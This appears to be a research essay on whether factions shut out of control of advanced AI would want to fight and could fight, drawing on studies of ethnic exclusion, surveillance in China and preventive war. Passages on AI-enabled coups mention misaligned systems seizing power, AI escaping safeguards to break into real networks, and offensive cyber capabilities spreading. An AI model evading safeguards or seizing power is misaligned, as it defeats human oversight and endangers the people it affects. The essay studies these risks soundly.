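Excluded groups may also expect less from nonviolence. A peaceful campaign often depends on soldiers and officials refusing to obey orders, and an excluded group has fewer relatives and friends among them. In *Effective for Whom?*, Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found that nonviolence improved the chance of success only for dominant groups. The World (2021) puts the advantage at roughly 20%. For excluded groups, violent and nonviolent campaigns were similarly unlikely to succeed.

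In *Resistance is Not Futile* (*Journal of Peace Research*, January 2026), Bivens and Thurber reached the more hopeful conclusion that minorities did better with nonviolent campaigns than with violent ones. They collected new data that track which ethnic groups took part in a campaign as its membership changed, including coalitions of several groups. Nonviolent campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged groups. But the comparison between tactics is more useful to an excluded group's leaders, because they can choose the group's tactics but not whether it is privileged.

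Even that comparison does not show how much a rebel movement would gain by giving up its weapons. Leaders may choose peaceful protest where they expect the government to tolerate it, and any tactic would be more likely to succeed there. They may also take up arms for aims that governments rarely concede, such as independence.

Nonviolent campaigns can help excluded groups even when those groups did not start them. In *How Civil Resistance Improves Inclusive Democracy*, Bogati, Firawati and colleagues studied political transitions around the world from 1945 to 2014. Transitions that began with unarmed civil resistance brought larger gains in political inclusion for previously excluded groups.

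### Experiments on attitudes

Manekin and Mitts ran two experiments, in the United States and Israel, to find out why nonviolence works less well for minorities. They randomly assigned what each participant saw, which can rule out reverse causation. Participants judged nonviolent resistance by an ethnic minority to be more violent, and in greater need of policing, than identical resistance by the majority. A government may therefore face less political backlash for suppressing an excluded group's peaceful protest, though its decision to suppress would depend on much besides public opinion.

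*Two Dilemmas in the Politics of Ethnic Federalism* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, February 2026) presents two survey experiments from Ethiopia. Since 1991 the country has had ethnic federalism, which gives power to regional states whose borders follow the settlement of ethnic groups. The borders have never matched settlement exactly, and in the 2007 census about 1.6 million of some 25 million Oromo, the largest group, lived outside the Oromo state.

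In 2022 the researchers surveyed over 900 students at an Ethiopian university. In the first experiment, they asked the students to consider living in a state where their group was either the majority or a minority. They expected students assigned to the majority to want more power for the states. According to a 2025 draft of the article, they found no such effect, whether or not the student shared the national leader's ethnicity. In an exploratory analysis, they did find the effect among politically and ethnically intolerant students, but searching through subgroups sometimes turns up a difference by chance.

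In the second experiment, students chose between hypothetical systems of government that differed in who controlled the police, cultural policy and public jobs. Control of the police mattered most to them, followed by cultural policy, while control of public jobs made little difference. The result for public jobs is surprising if they are one of the main things that excluded groups resent losing, and it seems at odds with the Kurdish evidence. But Tezcür and Gurses studied whether members of one's own group get hired, which is different from who controls hiring.

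Random assignment makes it possible to tell whether the description of a student's position changed the answer. But imagining life as a minority for a few minutes is very different from spending decades under a hostile police force. The students also stated a preference about a constitution rather than a willingness to fight, and they were more tolerant than most Ethiopians. The survey took place during the war in Tigray, so it missed anyone who had left the university to fight.

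## Would factions shut out of advanced AI or future resources have the motive to fight?

No data exist on factions shut out of control over advanced AI, meaning authority over how its developers train, direct and release the most capable systems. We therefore have to judge by analogy whether such factions would want to fight. The record of ethnic conflict suggests which conditions turn exclusion into a motive for war, and we can ask whether a given faction would meet them. But we can't apply the threefold odds of rebellion for excluded ethnic groups to a software company or a country like Canada.

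The factions that could be shut out are states without a leading AI developer, publics with no say in what the developers do, firms that have fallen behind, and communities whose values would get no share of the resources that AI makes available. The analogy with excluded ethnic groups is weakest for states, because a state that attacked another over AI would start an international war, and the studies of exclusion cover civil wars.

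### Who controls advanced AI, and who has asked for a say

American companies make the most powerful models, and the United States and China have a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The American government can overrule these companies. In 2026 the developer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions.

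"Middle powers" is a loose term for countries with some influence that rank below the United States and China. None of them can match American or Chinese AI on its own, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway had launched. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems pass agreed levels of capability. By the end of October more than 30 leaders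 had backed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

The United States, China and India did not sign. At the UN Security Council, the American president's science adviser rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The United States and China instead agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) describes this as a private room for the two leading powers.

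The signatories want a say over safety but did not ask for seats on company boards or a share of the profits, so their call is only partly a complaint about exclusion.

### Shared identity

People usually inherit their ethnicity, and neighbours, employers and police often assign it to them based on a name or an accent. Members therefore can't easily leave their group to escape its position, which gives them a reason to improve that position together.

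A single state already has this kind of identity and a government to act on it, but the excluded states as a bloc have neither. In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, urged middle powers to unite or be "on the menu". Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* reports a patchy response nine months later. Countries disagree about who counts as a middle power, and Brazil, South Africa and India question whether Canada should lead them. The leading powers could also split such a bloc by offering some of its members access.

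Rival firms have even less to hold them together, because their engineers can take jobs with the winner and their investors can buy its shares. People who dislike what AI companies are doing may have little else in common. Communities of shared values vary more, since many religions have leaders, meeting places and members who were born into them, while few secular moral outlooks have any of these.

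AI could also strengthen existing identities. If a government that excludes an ethnic minority acquires powerful AI and uses it to benefit the ruling group, the minority has another reason to resent its exclusion. The evidence on ethnic exclusion would then apply directly rather than by analogy.

### Comparison with those in control

Excluded ethnic groups often live beside the people in power and can see who gets the government jobs. It is harder to tell who has which AI capabilities, because a company can use its best systems internally for months before outsiders learn what those systems can do.

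Governments can see which countries have access to a given model. How much a country without access would resent it depends on what Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes local governments and research networks in Kenya, Nigeria and India that build health care and farming tools on open models, which anyone can download. If such models stay close to the frontier, these countries will have less reason to resent being denied the best systems. If one company or a small group pulls far ahead and Washington restricts access to its systems, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the world to divide into AI haves and have-nots.

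A country in the second group might still be richer and healthier than before. Whether its people felt deprived would depend on whether they compared themselves with their own past or with Americans.

### Injustice and blame

An excluded ethnic group can appeal to nationalism, which holds that peoples should rule themselves. A state that governs a people without giving it any share in power breaks a principle that the state itself usually claims to follow. No equally strong norm entitles people to a share in another country's technology. Property rights support the companies and their investors, who can say that they built the systems and took the risk.

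People excluded from advanced AI can object more convincingly to its dangers than to being denied its profits. Someone with no claim on a company's profits can still object to the company putting their life at risk without asking. The leaders who signed the September call made this argument, citing AI systems that had got around safeguards and broken into real computer networks. Citizens of democracies can add that their own governments should control anything so powerful. They also have votes and courts, which many excluded ethnic groups lack or cannot use effectively.

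In the Afrobarometer surveys, feeling unfairly treated predicted support for violence, but feeling poorer did not. If that pattern held for AI, a wide gap in wealth would be less dangerous than a belief that those in control had cheated or endangered everyone else.

Ethnic groups can usually blame one government. People who lose out from AI could blame the developers, the American or Chinese government, or their own leaders for failing to invest. The managing director of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, blames the developers, arguing in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the world is losing control over the companies rather than over the technology. When blame is spread this widely, it is hard to build a movement against any one target. A government order cutting off access, like the one in June 2026, focuses the blame on one government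 because everyone who loses access knows who took it away.

### Religious minorities, parties and classes

Exclusion might motivate war only when it runs along ethnic lines. The best test on another kind of group, *Does discrimination breed grievances* (Basedau, Fox and colleagues, 2017), is discouraging for theories based on grievance. It covered 433 religious minorities in 127 developing countries from 1990 to 2008, including minorities that had never organised politically, which EPR leaves out. The researchers scored 29 kinds of restriction, such as limits on building places of worship, and recorded a grievance when members or representatives of a minority complained of discrimination.

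Discrimination led to more complaints. The estimated probability of a grievance rose from about 2% at the lowest level of discrimination to about 12% at the highest. But neither grievances nor discrimination had a robust link to armed conflict. Of the almost 150 minorities that faced discrimination and complained about it in the same year, only about 20 also fought.

This study measures grievance directly, whereas most researchers using EPR have to assume it. But its index covers restrictions on religion, and Basedau and colleagues concede that exclusion from political power and wealth might matter more. They looked separately at complaints about matters such as jobs and under-representation in government, and found no link to violence there either. Their measure records whether a group complained, not how angry it was, and it probably misses people who were too frightened to speak up. Of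 the 19 minorities that faced the heaviest discrimination and voiced grievances, 14 did not engage in violence, and all 14 lived under authoritarian governments such as those of China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

Complaints about autonomy were a partial exception, since minorities that had voiced them seemed more likely to be involved in conflict, though not on every measure of violence. This is weak evidence that a dispute over who governs is more dangerous than one over how those in charge treat people. Huber and Basedau note in *Religious Minorities' Grievances and Peaceful or Violent Protest* that earlier research had linked religious discrimination to civil war, so their null result is part of a mixed set of findings.

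Governments also exclude people by party or class. The Varieties of Democracy project collects experts' ratings of how much each country does this, including in access to state jobs and public services. Researchers can use these ratings to test whether countries that exclude a party's supporters have more wars, but country-level ratings cannot show that those supporters were the ones who fought.

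Colombia shows that excluding political parties from power can at least contribute to civil war. From 1958 to 1974, its Liberal and Conservative parties alternated the presidency and divided government posts between them, which shut other parties out. Several guerrilla movements formed in those years. One of them, M-19, took its name from the date of the 1970 presidential election, which its founders believed the government had stolen. But Colombia also had bitter disputes over land, and the state had little presence in much of the countryside, so exclusion was far from the only cause. Exclusion from advanced AI would probably resemble exclusion by party or class more than exclusion by ethnicity, and there is less evidence on those kinds of exclusion.

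### Control, use and income

A faction can lack control of advanced AI and still use it or receive money from it.

| | With AI | Nearest parallel in ethnic politics |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Deciding what developers build, release or shut down | Real influence in the central executive |
| Use | Running the systems for one's own purposes | Access to public services |
| Income | Dividends, tax revenue or grants | A share of the national budget or oil revenue |

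Regional autonomy seems to reduce rebellion even when a group has no share in central government. But autonomy still gives the group control over matters such as schools and taxes, so this doesn't show that factions would accept the use of AI and income from it in place of control. The nearest equivalent to autonomy for AI is a country that runs capable models on its own computers and decides what they may do there. A subscription to a foreign model gives a country much less control, since someone else can cancel it.

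Ethnic groups seem more likely to fight over territory soon after losing their autonomy. A government that offers a faction access to advanced AI or future resources and then withdraws it may therefore cause more anger than one that never offered it.

The evidence that higher incomes reduce the motive to fight is mixed. Wealth did not stop the Slovenes and Croats from wanting to leave Yugoslavia, but careers in the Turkish state may have reduced Kurdish recruitment to the insurgency. Benefits to individuals may therefore weaken a movement even when they do not meet its leaders' demands.

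### Proposals to share the gains

Some proposals would share only income. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above some extremely high level, but the recipients would have no say in what the companies built.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) also proposes sharing some control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. Private companies would develop it under the host government's rules and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. One of Bostrom's reasons is that this would give rival states an alternative to "resentment and overt hostility". He points out that if the United States nationalised the work, 95.8% of the world's population would have no ownership or influence. Although very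 few people own most of the world's shares, he estimates that a national project would distribute gains and influence more unequally than the stock market does.

Investors' control would depend on the type of share. Bostrom gives an example with three classes, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company issues 90% of its shares in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, and every share earns the same profit.

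| Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

A foreign government that bought a fifth of the company in shares that carry one vote each would receive a fifth of the profits and 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, and his numbers are only an illustration. Even a large foreign shareholder could not stop the host government from banning a product or restricting its export.

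One reason to insist on control is that a shareholder without it relies on a promise that the host government could break once its AI had made it much stronger than everyone else. Bostrom proposes deterring such a breach through treaties and by placing data centres in several countries, which could seize them as a last resort. These measures work by giving other governments some control, which supports the argument that income alone is not enough.

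Money also does little to reassure a government that fears attack. Bostrom accepts that countries such as China might pursue their own AI projects even if they held large stakes in American companies, and claims only that shared ownership might make those projects less urgent or smaller. Shared ownership might do more for ordinary citizens and smaller investors, who could not build advanced AI anyway and may care mostly about their living standards.

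### Claims on resources that nobody holds yet

Advanced AI might eventually allow people to settle other star systems, and whoever controls the AI could then decide who gets them. Bostrom calculates that if one person had 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every living person could have ten solar systems.

Whether that would satisfy a faction depends on what it wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, distinguishes wants that a small amount of resources can meet from wants that keep growing with the amount available. Suppose one faction owns 100 galaxies. It might satisfy a rival that wants only a comfortable life for its members by giving up one of them. If both factions want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, every galaxy one gains is a loss to the other. Some wants are also positional, meaning that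 a faction wants more than its rival has, and no division can satisfy two factions that both want this.

Factions with similar values can still struggle to reach a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both want to devote resources to worship, but of different gods. Each has less to offer the other than to offer an environmentalist, who wants something else. Factions with different aims can sometimes both get nearly everything they want, for example if one takes the Milky Way and the other the remaining galaxies. But a majority could still ban the one thing a minority cares about, even if allowing it would take almost nothing from the majority.

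Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn about threats. If one faction cares greatly about animals and another does not, the second could threaten to mistreat animals unless it gets more resources. A faction might then have a motive to fight even if it had a generous share of resources.

Few people now have views on how to divide galaxies. Hardly any organisations represent a faction on the subject, so few such factions would be politically relevant by EPR's standards. Early bargaining might therefore be easy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that many people would now be satisfied with a limited amount of goods, but might want ever more once they were very rich.

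Most people have never had a share of distant galaxies and do not expect one, so being denied one should produce little anger, as with long-standing exclusion. Being denied a share would feel more like downgrading if people believed that space already belonged to everyone. They could cite the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory in space and calls for its use to benefit all countries. States also have something to lose on Earth, because a rival that grew much faster with AI could turn its wealth into military power.

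The closest parallel is the fear of exclusion, which contributed to the Sunni insurgency in Iraq. Factions that expect to be shut out of advanced AI or future resources could fight before anyone has taken anything from them.

The fear would be greater if they expected the division to be permanent. An excluded ethnic group can wait for the ruler to die or lose office. In the model that Francois and colleagues applied to African cabinets, a ruler with a 10% yearly chance of losing power for unrelated reasons could safely exclude 21% of the population. With a 1% chance, the safe share is 2.1%, and with no chance, it is zero. AI that kept its controllers in power indefinitely would remove this reason to wait. The calculation assumes, however, that the excluded could win a revolt.

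## Would excluded factions have the means to fight?

Excluded ethnic groups have been more able to rebel where the state was weak, the group was large, its members had territory or a refuge where they could organise, and someone abroad gave them weapons or shelter. Factions shut out of control of advanced AI would meet these conditions very unevenly.

| | Excluded state | Excluded public | Rival firm | Community of shared values |
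|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could fight | An army | Millions, mostly unarmed | Almost none | Usually few |
| Territory or refuge | Its own country | Little beyond the government's reach | None | Usually none |
| Outside backing | Allies, or the other leading power | Foreign governments | Its home government | Sympathisers abroad |
| Pressure short of fighting | Trade, minerals, diplomacy | Votes, strikes, taxes | Lawsuits, lobbying | Votes, boycotts |

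An excluded state already has fighters and territory, but it would have to fight another state, probably one of the two strongest in the world. Excluded publics have many members, and greater size raised the odds of rebellion among excluded ethnic groups, but the government they would be fighting already has police where they live. Firms and most communities of shared values could hardly fight unless a state fought for them.

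Whether an excluded faction can get outside backing depends on how many powers have advanced AI. While the United States and China compete, a faction excluded by one can seek help from the other, much as the PKK found shelter in Syria. If one power's AI became far more advanced than everyone else's, no outside patron could offer comparable help.

AI is most likely to change the first condition, the weakness of the state. Fearon and Laitin argue that rebels survive because the government cannot find them. AI could help the government find them by searching huge amounts of data for particular people.

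### Roads help governments and rebels

A technology that helps a government reach its people can also help them reach each other. Müller-Crepon, Hunziker and Cederman (2021), in *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel*, studied this with African roads. They turned old Michelin maps into a digital road atlas and used travel times to measure how easily the government could get from the capital to each ethnic group, and how easily the group's members could get to each other. They combined the two in one ratio:

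relational state capacity = access from the capital / connections within the group

Between 1997 and 2016, groups with a low value of this ratio had more rebel organisations and militias in their settlement areas. A 10% lower ratio was associated with 1.8% more armed groups and 1.3% more battles between them and the government.

Past conflict may have influenced where governments built roads. Müller-Crepon and colleagues therefore used estimates of where people lived in 1880 to simulate the road network that would minimise travel time between each country's inhabitants. Two similar groups equally far from the capital could differ in this network because only one lay on the best route between two big towns. When the simulated roads were used as an instrumental variable, a 10% lower ratio led to 3.7% more armed groups. The estimated increase in battles with the government was still 1.3%, but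 it was less certain and came mainly from the government's access. Better connections within a group led to more armed groups and more fighting among them, but no clear increase in fighting against the state.

Müller-Crepon and colleagues suggest that phone masts and internet cables also help both sides. If AI does too, its effect on rebellion depends on how much each side gains from it. If a government and its opponents both become twice as good at organising, neither gains an advantage. The government gains one if it has better AI systems, or if AI is more useful for watching people than for organising them.

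### Digital surveillance in China

Most of the direct evidence on surveillance comes from China. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population databases, identity checks at stations and hotels, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. The government introduced it in stages, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that did not yet have it. Counties that had completed the first stage spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security, depending on the estimation method. In counties with the new cameras, political arrests rose by about 0.1 a year, a large increase given the average of 0.13.

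Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the system. Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to buy off both with public services, but once he can identify the committed ones, it is cheaper to arrest them. An excluded group under such a government could therefore lose its organisers and some of the services the government had provided for fear of unrest.

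By 2017 the counties with cameras no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data do not show which explanation is correct.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Chinese police buy more of it after protests, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause them. To avoid this problem, the study used weather that makes unrest more likely in a prefecture when people elsewhere in China are protesting. This weather had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect by about a quarter, though this estimate is imprecise. When police had also bought cameras, a similar increase cut it by more than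 half. Cameras without facial recognition made no detectable difference, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought.

These effects are on protests, public demands and threats, which are much less serious than rebellion. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Rørbæk argues that suppressing protest can also make war more likely if it convinces people that peaceful methods are useless. To prevent a rebellion, surveillance would have to stop armed groups from organising too, as Syria's informers did among the Kurds for decades without AI.

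Surveillance might also provoke resistance. In a talk summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that digital surveillance deters political participation and is unintrusive enough to expand without much opposition. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) asked over 2,000 people about four increasingly intrusive measures, and told some of them that the state intends to use surveillance for control. They argue that people weigh the benefits against the risks, and so may accept one measure and reject another. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan add that surveillance makes people more compliant at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it. Such surveys may understate opposition, because people who believe the state is watching have reason to answer cautiously.

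### Whether repression becomes more precise

In several of the case histories, governments that could not identify their real opponents used random violence, which led more people to join the rebels. If AI helps governments find those opponents, it could remove one of the main ways exclusion leads to war.

Xu's results do not directly test whether excluded factions would have the means to fight. Stable dictatorships already rarely use large-scale indiscriminate violence, so the additional arrests in China replaced public spending rather than massacres. Two studies that Xu cites are more relevant. Dimitrov and Sassoon compared the security services of Bulgaria and Iraq, and found that Bulgaria replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted repression once it had detailed information about individuals. Sullivan found that police in Guatemala could destroy opposition organisations by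 targeting their secret preparations, while repressing open protest led to more dissent.

The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied killings in Syria's civil war and found that government violence was more targeted where people had good internet access and more indiscriminate where they did not. Better information made some of the killing more precise, but the government still killed indiscriminately elsewhere.

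Xinjiang, in western China, is a stronger warning. From 2017 the government detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims there, while running some of the most intensive digital surveillance in the world. Officials treated ordinary religious practice as a sign of danger, so better data helped them find more people to detain. Precise information protects innocent people only if the government wants to spare them. No large rebellion followed, which fits the earlier finding that extreme repression can leave rebels unable to recruit. AI may therefore make an excluded group less likely to rebel while worsening its treatment.

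### Rulers who need fewer people

People without a share in power can still put pressure on a government that needs their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. Even collecting taxes and keeping order require most people to comply willingly. If AI and robots did most of the work and the fighting, a strike would do the government little harm, and there would be few soldiers left to refuse an order.

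In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought apply similar reasoning to seizures of power. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working. AI systems loyal to a small group could take over both roles and then protect the new rulers from everyone they had excluded.

After police departments in China bought facial recognition, they hired fewer officers the following year and put a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs. This is a small sign that states may come to depend less on public cooperation, but the departments still needed officers, and hiring fewer of them is very different from running a state without that cooperation.

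Oil exporters offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less, because much of their revenue doesn't come from taxing citizens. Fearon and Laitin found that oil exports roughly doubled the risk of civil war in their data. They suggest that rulers with oil money have less reason to build the local administration that would also help them find rebels. AI could provide both income and surveillance, so a ruler who relied on it might be much safer than one who relied on oil.

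Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In these accounts, each loss of human influence leads to further losses. Jedlička is right that people might resist, but this does not show that they would succeed. They would probably have to act while employers and armies still needed them.

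Replacing people with AI could also endanger the ruler. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems, meaning AI systems with harmful aims of their own, to seize power. A ruler who replaced untrustworthy generals with such systems could still be overthrown from within.

### Sabotage by excluded states

An excluded state can fight back even if its rival's government does not depend on it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyber attacks and, if those failed, attack data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

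Sabotage requires less strength than rebellion. Rebels have to defeat the government or hold out until it makes concessions, but a state that only wants to stop a rival's AI project does not have to take it over or govern anyone. It might therefore have the means to prevent another state from dominating AI even if it had no chance of doing so itself.

A state that threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project would first have to know what to stop, and a company may keep its best systems secret. A project spread over many sites would be harder to disable than one in a single place. Sabotage might also only delay the project or make the rival more determined. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret nuclear programme. The rival could also retaliate, and if both sides had nuclear weapons, the result could be far worse than falling behind in AI. Most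 of the middle powers that want a say over AI could not make this threat credibly, and many of them are American allies.

The EPR studies of rebellion count only civil conflicts, so they don't measure how often exclusion leads to sabotage or interstate war, the kinds of conflict that excluded states are best equipped to start. They would not include an act of sabotage that killed nobody or an attack by a foreign army.

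### Small groups with capable models

Factions without an army could become more dangerous if powerful AI spreads. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the offensive capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model will reach other developers and eventually open models. Fewer people, with less expertise, could then disrupt important digital systems, and with the right timing they would not need overwhelming force.

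Open models have tended to follow the best closed ones within months, so excluded factions might never be far behind. Even a lag of a few months could matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly, because the holder of the newest system could use it to repair weaknesses before others could exploit them. The holder would probably also have much more computing power, so it could run many more copies even if excluded factions had an equally good model.

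A group that can disrupt a government's computers for a day still lacks the control needed to police a town or collect taxes, as a successful rebel movement eventually must. Cheap and capable AI may therefore make small attacks more common without making rebellions more likely to succeed. The danger is greater if the group has allies inside the government who are ready to exploit the confusion.

### Acting before the gap opens

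Kosovo's Albanians lost their self-rule years before cheap weapons became available, so waiting gave them the means to fight. A faction shut out of advanced AI might instead have less means to fight each year. If it expected this, it would have a reason to act before its rivals became much more powerful.

Suppose an excluded state would have a 40% chance of winning a war with the leading power now, but only a 5% chance in five years. If the war would do the excluded state damage equal to 20% of the value of everything at stake, fighting now is worth 40% − 20% = 20% of that value to it. If it waits, the leading power may offer it no more than the 5% it could then hope to win by force. A guaranteed 25% would be better than war for both sides. But in five years the excluded state could not punish the leading power for breaking the agreement, so it might not believe the offer. This is the usual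 explanation of preventive war.

Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI, as well as AI itself, could cause serious disruption. He calls a break in society caused by this expectation a "social singularity". Among other comparisons, he likens it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. In the same way, a state that wrongly expected permanent exclusion might attack a project that would never have excluded it. He supports the idea with social theory and historical analogies, but does not estimate how likely such disruption is.

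Ethnic groups are most likely to rebel soon after losing power, which gives some support to the idea that timing matters. But those groups had already suffered a loss, and there is much less evidence that people fight over a loss they only expect. The Sunni insurgency in Iraq is one example, but it was also a response to foreign occupation.

Excluded states would hesitate to act early because nobody can be sure a gap will open until it does, and a government would struggle to persuade its generals and voters to risk a war over something uncertain. If open models keep up with the best systems, states lose little by waiting. Each excluded state would also prefer another to take the risk, since all of them would benefit if the leader slowed down. It might be too late to act by the time the danger was obvious enough to overcome these doubts.

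Factions can also act early in ways that are less risky than fighting. Citizens can vote and strike while doing so still gives them influence. States can demand inspections and common standards while the leading powers still need those states' markets, minerals or military bases.

### What a holder of AI could safely share

A holder of advanced AI could try to prevent such conflicts by giving excluded factions a share, but would then face a version of the trade-off between coups and rebellions that Roessler describes in Africa. A partner who can direct the most capable systems may be able to use them to seize everything. Revoking that partner's share would also be harder than dismissing a distrusted minister, because the holder could not reliably take back a model the partner had copied.

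Partners are harder to satisfy when control of advanced AI is worth more. In the model of Francois and colleagues, an insider's reward must at least match his expected gain from a coup. Suppose one coup attempt in ten would succeed, and control of advanced AI would be worth ten times everything the holder can share out today. A single insider would then have to receive everything the holder can share today to stay loyal. The holder could instead promise him part of the later gains, but the insider would have to trust that promise.

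AI could also make exclusion safer for the ruler. In the invented example used earlier to explain Roessler's argument, a ruler who expelled a partner still had a 1% yearly risk of losing power, because one rebellion in ten succeeded. If surveillance and automated weapons reduced that to one in a hundred, the risk would fall to 0.1%. Rulers might therefore exclude more groups even as rebellion became less common. This reasoning does not apply to excluded states with nuclear weapons, which could devastate a rival without defeating it.

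Sharing income is usually less dangerous for the holder. A household or small country cannot use a payment to take over an AI project. But a large state could spend the money on its own computing power and engineers, so even income can strengthen a serious rival. Income also leaves the recipients dependent on the holder's goodwill.

As a compromise, the holder could agree to let each of several governments veto the training or release of the most powerful systems. Each could then block a project but not use the systems itself. The veto would reassure these governments only if the holder could not ignore it. Roessler and Ohls found that power sharing in weak states lasts when each side could retake the capital if the other shut it out. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for the governments to have advanced systems of their own or physically control some of the data centres, but they might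 then also be strong enough to try to seize the rest.
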